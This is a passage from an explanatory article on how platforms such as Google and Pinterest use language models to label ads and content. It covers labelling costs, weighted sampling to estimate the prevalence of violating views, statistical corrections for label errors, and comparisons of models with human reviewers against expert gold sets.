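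Google also said that wrongful suspensions of advertisers had fallen by 80%, and credited Gemini's ability to distinguish credible offers from deceptive ones. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that a Google executive also credited identity checks on advertisers and more precise enforcement. Google blocked 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts, so some of the fall in wrongful suspensions could have come from suspending fewer accounts overall. Google did not give the number of wrongful suspensions in either year.

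The 99% figure can only include violations that Google knows about. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University looked for others with AdLens, a tool that labels ads using several models, including some of Google's own open ones. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* described AdLens in September 2026. The researchers collected about 188,000 software ads from Google's public archive. AdLens labelled 238 as scareware (such as fake virus warnings), 3,346 as making false claims, and 258 as hiding who was behind them. Together these ads had well over 100 million views in Europe.

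These numbers don't measure how many mistakes Google made. The researchers reported more than 20 of the ads to Google, which judged most of them compliant, according to Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*. Google may have been wrong about those ads, or the researchers may have applied a stricter standard than Google's policy. But some ads that Google agreed were violations could still be seen a week later.

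In one case, Google removed a reported ad that led to a website linked to a malware campaign, but 41 other ads leading to the same site kept running. Google's 2024 method copied labels between images that looked alike, so it would not necessarily connect ads that share only a destination. Blocking every ad that leads to a malicious site would stop them all, but one of the researchers, Ritik Roongta, told Help Net Security that the people behind such ads often change sites.

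### The price of a million labels

Companies usually pay for a model by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. They pay for images in tokens too. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest uses about 3,000 tokens for the policy prompt and 400 for each image, and allows the model at most 100 tokens to explain its label. One million labels therefore take about 3.4 billion input tokens and up to 100 million output tokens.

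Levi and colleagues published costs in 2025 that work out to 7.4 cents per million input tokens for GPT-4o-mini and $1.25 for GPT-4o. The table applies those prices to Pinterest's prompt, on the assumption that output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 3.4 billion tokens | $252 | $4,257 |
| Output: 100 million tokens | $30 | $501 |
| One million labels | about $280 | about $4,760 |

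These figures are rough, partly because different models turn the same image into different numbers of tokens. At Zefr's 65 cents, a million human labels would cost $650,000, although an image should take less time to review than a minute of video.

AdLens reports a more recent price, from 2026, of $1.57 an hour to rent a graphics processor, which finished the model labelling in under 12 hours for less than $19. A server cost another $96. The total is about a tenth of a cent for each of the 112,761 ads left after removing duplicates, or roughly $1,000 per million. That is the price of screening an ad, since a cheaper similarity search chose which ads the labelling models would see.

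At the 2025 prices, labeling all 400 million of Google's images with Pinterest's prompt would cost about $112,000 using GPT-4o-mini and $1.9 million using GPT-4o. Human labeling would cost $260 million. A company of Google's size could afford either model, although it would still need enough computing capacity and would need each label before the ad ran. The case for sending only one image in a thousand to a model is therefore weaker than it was in 2024.

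Most of the input is the same policy text sent a million times. Some developers charge less for repeated text, which Dobi and colleagues say reduces Pinterest's costs further. A company could also shorten the policy, but halving it would save only about $110 per million labels with GPT-4o-mini. Reviewing 170 more appeals at 65 cents each would cancel that saving. The missing detail could easily lead to that many, since adding detailed rules roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts in the Bluesky test.

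### When the cheaper label costs more

The combined cost of a label and its mistakes matters more than the label's price alone. Zefr's published precision and recall imply that the human reviewers made about 38 mistakes on the 1,500 videos and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made about 156. The reviewers cost $946 more and made 118 fewer mistakes, or about $8 for each mistake avoided. If a mistake costs an advertiser less than that on average, the model costs less overall. An ad's brief appearance beside the wrong video might cost very little, but an alcohol ad beside a children's programme could bring legal trouble.

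The type of mistake matters too. Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 117 videos and missed about 39, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 58 and missed about 125. The two models' costs differed by only $3. An advertiser worried about unsuitable videos should choose Flash-Lite, and one that mostly wants a large audience might prefer GPT-4o-mini.

A hypothetical platform reviews one million ads, of which 10,000 violate a policy. It can use either of two models, each of which catches 9,000 of the violating ads. The cheaper model costs $280 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ads. The more expensive one costs $4,760 and wrongly flags 1%. The platform blocks every ad that its model flags. It also pays people 65 cents per item to check 5,000 randomly chosen labels and to review appeals. Every advertiser whose ad is wrongly blocked appeals.

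| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels | $280 | $4,760 |
| Human checks of 5,000 labels | $3,250 | $3,250 |
| Harmless ads blocked | 19,800 | 9,900 |
| Human review of appeals | $12,870 | $6,435 |
| Total | $16,400 | $14,445 |

Although the cheaper labels save almost $4,500, the decisions cost almost $2,000 more. In both cases the platform spends more on people than on the model. These error rates are invented, and a higher price does not guarantee fewer mistakes, as GPT-4o's results at Zefr showed. A company would need to test both models on its own gold set before choosing one.

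The result also depends on how many advertisers appeal. If fewer than about 70% do, the cheaper model costs the platform less, even though it blocks twice as many harmless ads. The advertisers who don't appeal lose sales, but the platform's review budget doesn't include that loss. A platform that looks only at its own costs could therefore choose the worse model because few advertisers appeal.

The 5,000 checks would include only about 50 violating ads, too few to measure recall well. A larger sample would cost more, but human labels can also improve the model. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an ad-review system in which people check a sample of the ads and engineers use their labels for further training.

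The platform could instead have people review every flagged ad before blocking it. With the more expensive model, that would mean 18,900 reviews at a cost of about $12,300. If the reviewers made no mistakes, there would be no wrongful blocks and no appeals to handle, so the total cost would rise by only about $5,900, or 59 cents for each wrongful block avoided. With the cheaper model, people would have to review 28,800 ads, and the total would again be almost $2,000 higher than with the more expensive one. Reviewers would still not catch the 1,000 violating ads that the model missed, because they would see only the ads it flagged.

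To catch those as well, people would have to label all one million ads. Even if they never made a mistake, this would cost about $58 for each error avoided, compared with $8 in Zefr's test. More than half of Zefr's videos belonged in the category under test, and the model was often wrong. Here, almost all the money would pay people to label harmless ads that the model had already labelled correctly.

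## How Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content

Pinterest uses a model labeller to estimate daily how much of what people see on the platform breaks its rules. User reports miss a lot of violations, although counting them would be simpler. Dobi and colleagues, who built the system, note that people under-report many harms and don't report violating content they went looking for. Rare kinds of violation also produce too few reports to show a trend. The think tank Lisbon Council charted data from Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) showing that 12% of British children aged 11 to 17 who had come across harmful content used a platform's reporting tool.

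A rise in reports could also mean either more violations or just a more visible report button. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports correlates only weakly with prevalence.

### Counting views instead of posts

For one policy and one day, prevalence is

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The sums run over every item that anyone saw.

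Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000 posts violate a policy. If those 10 posts get 50 of the day's 100,000 views, prevalence is 0.05%. If one of them spreads and the 10 together get 5,000 of the 100,000 views, prevalence is 5%, although the share of violating posts is still 1%.

Prevalence doesn't show how views of violating content were distributed among users. A thousand people might have seen one violating post each, or a few people might have seen hundreds. Dobi and colleagues suggest also tracking the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, but this would require a different kind of sample.

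### Drawing the daily sample

Tens of millions of items can receive views on Pinterest in a day, so the company labels a sample. If it chose items in proportion to their views and 0.1% of views went to violating content, a sample of 50,000 would contain only about 50 violations. Chance alone could then move the day's estimate by 28% in either direction.

Pinterest gets more violations into the sample by using risk scores from the models that help it enforce its policies. Each item gets a weight:

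w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's views and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε keeps every item's weight above zero.

To draw the sample, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so the system is more likely to choose them. It can do this in one pass through the day's records without holding them all in memory.

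The model labeller then receives each chosen item's image or video frames, its title and other text, and a policy prompt that specialists have reviewed. It returns a label with a short reason and a confidence rating. The sampling method is older than the model labeller, and Facebook published code for a similar one in 2017. When people did the labelling, Pinterest could make these measurements only monthly or quarterly.

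### Why the risk score does not bias the estimate

The sample contains far too many violations to represent the platform, so the system has to undo the effect of its own choices. It divides each item's views by the probability of choosing that item. The estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance of picking the item on any one draw and the sums run over the draws. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which two survey statisticians published in 1943. It assumes that the same item can be drawn more than once. Pinterest can also draw without repeats, using a slightly different formula that gives similar results.

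The table shows a platform with five items and 10,000 views. Two items violate the nudity policy and have 200 views between them, so the true prevalence is 2%.

| Item | Views | Risk score | Weight | Chance per draw | Violating? | Views ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 6,000 | 0.01 | 60 | 15% | No | 40,000 |
| Garden plan | 3,000 | 0.02 | 60 | 15% | No | 20,000 |
| Swimwear photo | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 40% | No | 2,000 |
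| Nude photo | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 20% | Yes | 500 |
| Cropped nude photo | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 10% | Yes | 1,000 |

Suppose the system makes 20 draws and each item comes up exactly as often as expected: the recipe and the garden plan three times each, the swimwear eight times, the nude photo four times and the cropped one twice. Six of the 20 draws, or 30%, are violating. The estimator instead divides (4 × 500) + (2 × 1,000) = 4,000 by the corresponding total for all 20 draws, 200,000, and gets 2%.

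Any other set of risk scores above zero would give the same answer on average. If the risk model badly misjudged the nude photo and scored it 0.1 instead of 0.8, its chance of selection would fall from 20% to about 3%. But each time the system did choose it, it would count for 3,300 views instead of 500. Multiplying the chance by the count gives 100 in both cases, which is the photo's actual number of views. (Because the estimate is a ratio, it can be slightly biased in small samples, but this bias fades as the sample grows.)

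A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated a platform with 300,000 items and made its risk scores progressively worse. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the range of estimates widened by 27% with moderately worse scores and 63% with much worse ones.

Relying too heavily on the risk score also makes the estimates less precise. In the same simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range by about 46%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1 because a few unlikely draws dominated each estimate.

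Reweighting can't correct for items that have no chance of being selected. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) warns that researchers face this problem when they label only texts containing certain keywords and then draw conclusions about all texts. Pinterest keeps every item's chance above zero by using ε and by giving items without a risk score the day's median. Choosing only suspicious items, as Google's ad-review system did, would make a prevalence estimate too low by an unknown amount.

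### How label errors distort a rare rate

So far the labels have been correct. If the model labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, the measured prevalence is

θᴸ = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of a million views, 1,000 go to violating content, and the model flags 900 of those views. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 other views. The measured prevalence is therefore 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

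Perfect recall would push the measured figure further up, to 0.20%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would bring the figure almost exactly to 0.1%, but only because the false positives would happen to cancel out the missed violations. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

The errors also distort trends. If a safety measure halved true prevalence to 0.05%, measured prevalence would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%. If a model update caused two more false positives per 10,000 harmless views, measured prevalence would rise by about 10% with no change in what users saw.

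Dobi and colleagues say that specialists who review the false positives usually find borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect content that users find unpleasant. But Pinterest counts false positives as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

### Correcting the measured rate

If a platform knows r and f, it can rearrange the equation to recover the true prevalence:

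θ = (θᴸ − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001) = 0.001, or 0.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare.

Estimating f is difficult. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless items to see how many the model wrongly flagged. If the actual false positive rate is 0.1%, they should find one on average, but the number will vary by chance. The table assumes that the platform knows the recall and the measured prevalence exactly.

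| False positives found | How often this happens | Estimated f | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% | −0.01% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.3% or more | −0.12% or lower |

About a quarter of the time, the correction gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. To get the corrected figure reliably within 10% of the true value, people would have to check about 470,000 randomly chosen harmless items. Getting within 50% would take about 19,000 items. At the 65 cents per item that Zefr paid for video reviews, the larger check would cost more than $300,000.

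Recall is much easier to estimate precisely enough. Checking 100 violating items would give a standard error of three percentage points, and an error of that size would change the corrected prevalence by only about 3%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. The study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

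Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and monitors the error rates. It starts applying the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the example above, f is more than half of measured prevalence, so Pinterest would correct the figure.

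The error rates also have to come from the content being measured. A gold set full of difficult cases would probably give a far higher false positive rate than ordinary recipes and garden plans would. Popular items might be harder or easier to label than obscure ones, so Pinterest measures errors on items drawn with the same weights as the main sample. Mismatched error rates can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He used models to grade the answers of two other models and corrected both sets of grades with one shared pair of error rates. In one test, the corrected result indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

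### Combining model labels with a small human sample

Another method doesn't estimate recall and the false positive rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For prevalence, the platform takes the share of items that the model flagged and subtracts the model's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

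θ̂ = (share flagged by the model) − (average of model label minus human label)

Suppose a model labels 100,000 randomly chosen views and flags 5% as violating. The model and people both label another 1,000. In that smaller sample, the model flags 15 views that people consider harmless and misses 5 that people consider violating. Its count is therefore 10 too high, or 1% of the sample, so the corrected prevalence is 5% − 1% = 4%.

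Prediction-powered inference gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give plus or minus 1.2, and people would have to label nearly 1,900 views to get the same precision without the model. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to the same data, would give plus or minus 1.0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction for yes-or-no labels in large samples. Its intervals are valid for any model, but a more accurate model makes them narrower.

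Rare violations are harder to measure with this method too. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the earlier case, with a prevalence of 0.1%, recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It shows how many randomly chosen items people would have to label to get within 10% of the true prevalence if model labels were unlimited.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 384,000 |
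| Rogan–Gladen | 517,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 422,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 220,000 |

Two of the methods that use the model do worse than ignoring it, because its false positives are about as common as actual violations. The tuned version multiplies the model's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the uncertainty. Here the factor is about a half, and the number of human labels needed falls by more than 40%, though it remains very large.

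The Rogan–Gladen correction performs worst in this comparison, but it lets a platform measure the model's error rates once and apply them to many days of model labels, as long as the rates stay the same. With human labels alone, the platform would need a new sample every day.

A platform can also choose more carefully which items people check. Of the 1,899 flagged views in the earlier example, 900 were violating. Checking 400 flagged views would be enough to estimate that share within about five percentage points, but it would not measure the violations the model missed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes using the model's labels to decide which items people should check, with confidence intervals that stay valid whenever the checking stops. With ordinary intervals, stopping as soon as the result looks good enough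 can make it seem more certain than it is.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is riskier when violations are rare, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform where 20% of the unlabelled cases were abnormal. Workers missed fewer abnormal cases when the practice items used for feedback had a more even mix of normal and abnormal cases. Reviewers checking a typical sample of Pinterest content would find violations in far fewer than 20% of items. If they miss a violation that the model caught, the platform will count the model's correct label as a false positive.

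### Precision and savings in production

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. Over a year of daily runs, samples weighted by both views and risk scores contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items in the three areas as samples weighted by views alone.

Pinterest then compares one week's average with another's. With 50,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a relative change of 6.0% in one area, such as a rise in prevalence from 0.100% to 0.106%. In another area, it can detect a 6.5% change with 100,000 labels a day, and in a third, a 5.0% change with 10,000. The number of labels needed varies because violations are more common in some areas than others and the risk models are not equally good.

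These figures mean that a change of that size would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time. They assume that sampling errors are independent from day to day. A change in how the model applies the policy would affect every label, and averaging over a week would not remove its effect. Dobi and colleagues say that such changes, along with shifts in the topics people are viewing, often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Buying more labels would not reduce the variation from these sources.

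Pinterest's two papers on this system give different figures for its savings. Dobi and colleagues report that model labels arrive about 15 times faster than labels from an all-human workflow and cost less than a tenth as much. They also put the saving per 1,000 labels at about 95%, which would be twentyfold. Tian and colleagues compare the model with the majority vote of three people per item, and report savings of more than 30 times in cost and 10 times in turnaround. Three reviews should cost about three times as much as one, so a thirtyfold saving against three reviewers is roughly tenfold against one. The papers' cost figures may therefore differ mostly because they use different baselines.

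The system records where each sampled item was seen, so staff can also use the same daily sample to estimate prevalence separately for search results, a particular country or new content, without labelling more items. Estimates for small groups are less precise because they are based on fewer sampled items.

### Reusing the labels in product experiments

Pinterest also runs hundreds of experiments at once, each giving some users a changed version of the product. Labelling a separate sample for every version would be too expensive. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reuses its daily labels to estimate the share of violating views in each version.

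The system divides items into groups by their risk score, or by a similar score for other kinds of content, and uses the daily sample to estimate prevalence within each group. It then only has to count how many views each group received in each version of the product. Suppose 0.5% of views of low-scoring items and 40% of views of high-scoring items belong to a category. If 5% of a version's views go to high-scoring items, the estimate is (0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 40%), or about 2.5%. If a new filter cuts that share to 3%, the estimate falls to about 1.7%.

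Since January 2026, Pinterest has used this method on about 100 experiments a day, with no extra labelling cost. The method assumes that prevalence within each group is the same for all versions, but a filter could change it. In one experiment, direct model labelling found that a filter had reduced a category's prevalence by 0.70 percentage points, while the cheaper method estimated 1.03. Both found a clear reduction, but the cheaper method overstated it by nearly half. In 92% of about 300 checks, the cheaper method's 95% confidence interval included the figure from direct labelling.

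### Measurement without enforcement

Pinterest uses the labels in its prevalence system only for measurement, not to act against posts or users. A post labeled as violating may therefore stay up until something else leads Pinterest to remove it.

This separation matters because the statistical corrections apply only to totals. In the example with a prevalence of 0.1%, a correction could bring the measured rate down from 0.19% to 0.1%, but more than half of the flagged views would still be harmless, and the correction would not show which ones. A platform that removed every flagged item could therefore remove mostly harmless content, even if its prevalence estimate was accurate.

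It also makes the measurement a better test of enforcement. If Pinterest counted only what its enforcement models flagged, it would leave out the violations they missed, and the figure would change with the models' thresholds even if users saw the same content. The prevalence system uses those models' scores to choose items, but a different model labels the items. When Pinterest replaces a risk model, it runs the estimate with both the old and new scores to confirm that the results agree.

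People still decide what counts as a violation. Policy specialists review the prompt and label the gold set, and a new metric can launch only if the model's labels are close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people label a random subset of the daily sample so that Pinterest can detect drift. The model does most of the labelling, so fewer people have to look at harmful content.

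When the weekly average moves by more than the detectable amount, the system alerts the employee responsible for the metric. Pinterest is especially suspicious of upward spikes, because false positives push a rare rate up much more than missed violations push it down. Before accepting the change as real, Pinterest runs the model again on the same items and sends specialists the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

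In the five-item example, if the model wrongly labelled just the soup recipe as nudity, estimated prevalence would jump from 2% to 62%, because the recipe gets 60% of all views. A specialist could spot the mistake immediately. If specialists confirm that the labels are biased, Pinterest re-estimates the model's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

Specialists separately study heavily viewed items that are flagged day after day. They may find that the policy is ambiguous, that the model keeps making the same mistake, or that a new kind of violation is spreading. In the last case, they pass what they learn to the enforcement teams, so the measurements can still influence enforcement indirectly.

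Outsiders can't check most of this because Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations and the model's accuracy on each policy confidential, and reports only relative changes. Xu and colleagues give absolute figures of about 3.6% and 1.3% for two unnamed categories, but these may not be violations, since the system also tracks harmless subjects such as recipes and gardening. Meta publishes its prevalence estimates for violations such as adult nudity, so its users can at least see how common the company thinks those violations are.

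## How Pinterest checks its model against expert labels

Pinterest estimates prevalence using labels from a model, and people don't check most of those labels. To find out how far to trust them, the company tests the model on a gold set of examples labeled by experts. Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest builds this set and uses it to compare models, prompts and human reviewers.

### Choosing what the experts label

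Policy specialists label every item in the gold set and settle disagreements over difficult ones. Their time is scarce and expensive, so the set has to stay small.

A small random sample of Pinterest would consist mostly of recipes and living rooms, which hardly test an adult-content policy. The company instead collects candidates from user reports and its daily prevalence samples, and looks for the ones least like the items it already has:

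1. The system turns each candidate's image into an embedding, as Google's ad-review system does.
2. A small statistical model uses the embedding to estimate how likely such an item is to be in the gold set already.
3. The system gives priority to candidates with low scores and sends them to the specialists.
4. The newly labelled items go into a new version of the gold set, which nobody can edit afterwards. Each label stays linked to the version of the policy that the specialists applied.

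To measure coverage, Pinterest sorts all images into 256 groups by their embeddings and counts the groups that have at least one item in the gold set. A set with items in 192 of the groups has 75% coverage. One item is enough to cover a group, so a set with high coverage may still test some groups poorly. The groups also depend on what images look like, so a set with full coverage could still lack cases such as an innocent photograph with a caption advertising sex.

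Pinterest also measures how far the mix of content in the gold set differs from the mix on the platform, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P is a group's share of the gold set, Q is its share of ordinary content, and M is the average of the two. The sums run over all the groups. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If a platform's content were 90% recipes and 10% swimwear, a gold set split evenly between the two would score 0.15. Pinterest deliberately includes many rare and borderline items in its gold set, so it doesn't aim for zero.

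### Agreement and correctness

Suppose a gold set has 100 images, of which 50 violate a nudity policy. Ten of the other 50 show mastectomy scars, which the policy allows. Three reviewers catch every violation, but none knows about this exception, so they all flag those ten images too. They agree on all 100 images, which gives a kappa of 1, yet each has a false positive rate of 20%.

Three other reviewers know about the exception but work carelessly. Each flags ten harmless images, with no overlap among the three. Their false positive rate is also 20%, but any two of them agree on only 80 images, which gives a kappa of 0.58.

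A majority vote would remove the careless reviewers' mistakes, because no harmless image gets more than one vote against it, but it would not remove any of the mistakes about mastectomy scars. Measuring only agreement would make the worse panel, which misjudges those scars, look perfect. Measuring only correctness would make the two panels look the same, even though one needs to learn about an exception and the other needs to take more care.

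### Models against one reviewer

In February 2026, Tian and colleagues published a comparison on adult content, using a single trained, non-specialist reviewer as the baseline. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point differences from that reviewer.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
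| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt to minimise false positives | +19.5 | +43.5 | −1.0 |

The majority vote of three reviewers was better than a single reviewer on every measure here. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt came close to that majority on F1, but by flagging much more content, both correctly and incorrectly. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-5's false positive rate by 17 points and its recall by nearly 24. The prompt made far less difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flagged too much even when the prompt was meant to prevent it.

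Tian and colleagues suggest setting a target before adjusting a prompt, such as beating a single reviewer by 5% on informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. None of the eight combinations of model and prompt they tested matched the single reviewer on this measure. The closest, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, was 3 points below. These scores don't describe Pinterest's production systems, which combine several models.

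Dobi and colleagues later compared newer models with one reviewer in two policy areas, which they call A and B. They had tuned the prompts for area A to minimise false positives.

| Labeller | A: recall | A: false positive rate | A: F1 | B: recall | B: false positive rate | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
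| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The majority vote of three models came within 1.8 and 0.6 F1 points of one reviewer. In area A, giving GPT-5.4 the full policy document raised its F1 from 3.8 points below the reviewer to 0.2 above, but also raised its false positive rate by 5 points. The differences in this table are much smaller than in the February table, but the gold sets and prompts also differed, so the improvement can't all be credited to the models. Newer models have since superseded every model in both tables.

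### Are the models "on par" with people?

Dobi and colleagues conclude that their automated system performs "on par with human review". As evidence, they cite a model whose accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and whose F1 was within about 0.5%. Both figures match GPT-4.1's results in the February comparison, where GPT-4.1's false positive rate was 20 points higher than the reviewer's.

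The published differences are enough to estimate the actual rates. If π is the share of gold-set items that violate the policy, then

change in accuracy = π × (change in recall) − (1 − π) × (change in false positive rate)

For GPT-4.1, this gives −3.2 = 9.0π − 20.0(1 − π), so π is about 0.58. The changes in precision then imply that the single reviewer had a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 13%. On a gold set of 1,000 items, the results would look like this:

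| | One reviewer | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 580 | 435 | 487 |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged, out of 420 | 55 | 139 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 wrongly flags two and a half times as many harmless items but also catches more violations, so the two effects almost cancel out in F1. The extra false positives would still distort a prevalence estimate, especially when violations are rare. *Safety-Flag* reports the opposite problem with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that had a competitive overall score but missed nearly a fifth of harmful content.

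The newer results support the claim better. In area A, the majority vote of three models had a lower false positive rate than the reviewer, and in area B its rate was only 0.6 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher F1 than the majority vote in both areas, but also a higher false positive rate, so choosing by F1 would pick the wrong labeller for measuring rare violations.

One reviewer is also a low standard for measuring prevalence. Before Pinterest switched to a model, it used the majority vote of three people. The majority vote of three models scored 5.2 F1 points lower than the three-person vote in area A and 3.3 points lower in area B.

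### Why three models are worth fewer than three votes

Majority votes help most when labellers make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

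n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Across three datasets, the models' votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

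*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation, about 0.21, among ten open models that judged pairs of answers. Their unanimous agreement was worth about 3.5 independent votes. At correlations between 0.21 and 0.39, three models would be worth about 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. Neither experiment involved content policies, and Pinterest has not published how strongly its models' errors correlate. In Pinterest's newer table, however, a majority vote of three people beat one person in both areas, while a majority vote of three models did not beat the best single model in either.

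The models' majority vote was still useful in area A, where it matched the false positive rate of the two most cautious models and caught more violations than either. But even unanimous agreement among models can't replace checks against human labels, because a mistake that all the models share wouldn't show up in their votes.

### Hard cases and ordinary content

GPT-4.1's false positive rate on the February gold set works out to about 33%. At that rate across everything people see, Pinterest would count about a third of all views as adult-content violations even if there were none. The rate on ordinary content is presumably far lower, so the gold set is better for comparing labellers on difficult cases than for estimating their error rates in daily use.

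A test set can also contain far more violations than ordinary content, which inflates precision. In their Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues rated as unsafe 83.7% of the posts the network had already moderated, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts.

Pinterest gets error rates for ordinary content from the items that people check each day, but even an accurate average can hide mistakes concentrated in one kind of content. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

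Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. The false rise appeared because people address one another more often deep in a thread, and Haiku over-labeled such comments as toxic. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise.

Higher overall agreement with people did not prevent the problem. When the researchers made each model flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with people more than Google's Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling. Correcting Haiku's original labels with its average error rates more than doubled the false rise. Pinterest could have a similar problem when it compares prevalence between countries, or between search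 results and the home feed, if its model makes more errors in one than in the other.

Yue and Vance used the model's scores to choose which comments people should label, then used those labels to correct the pattern itself. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's results.

### Relabelling after a policy change

When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many items the change affects, and in which direction, before anyone alters a prompt or retrains a reviewer. Pinterest then tests all its labellers, human and automated, against the new labels.

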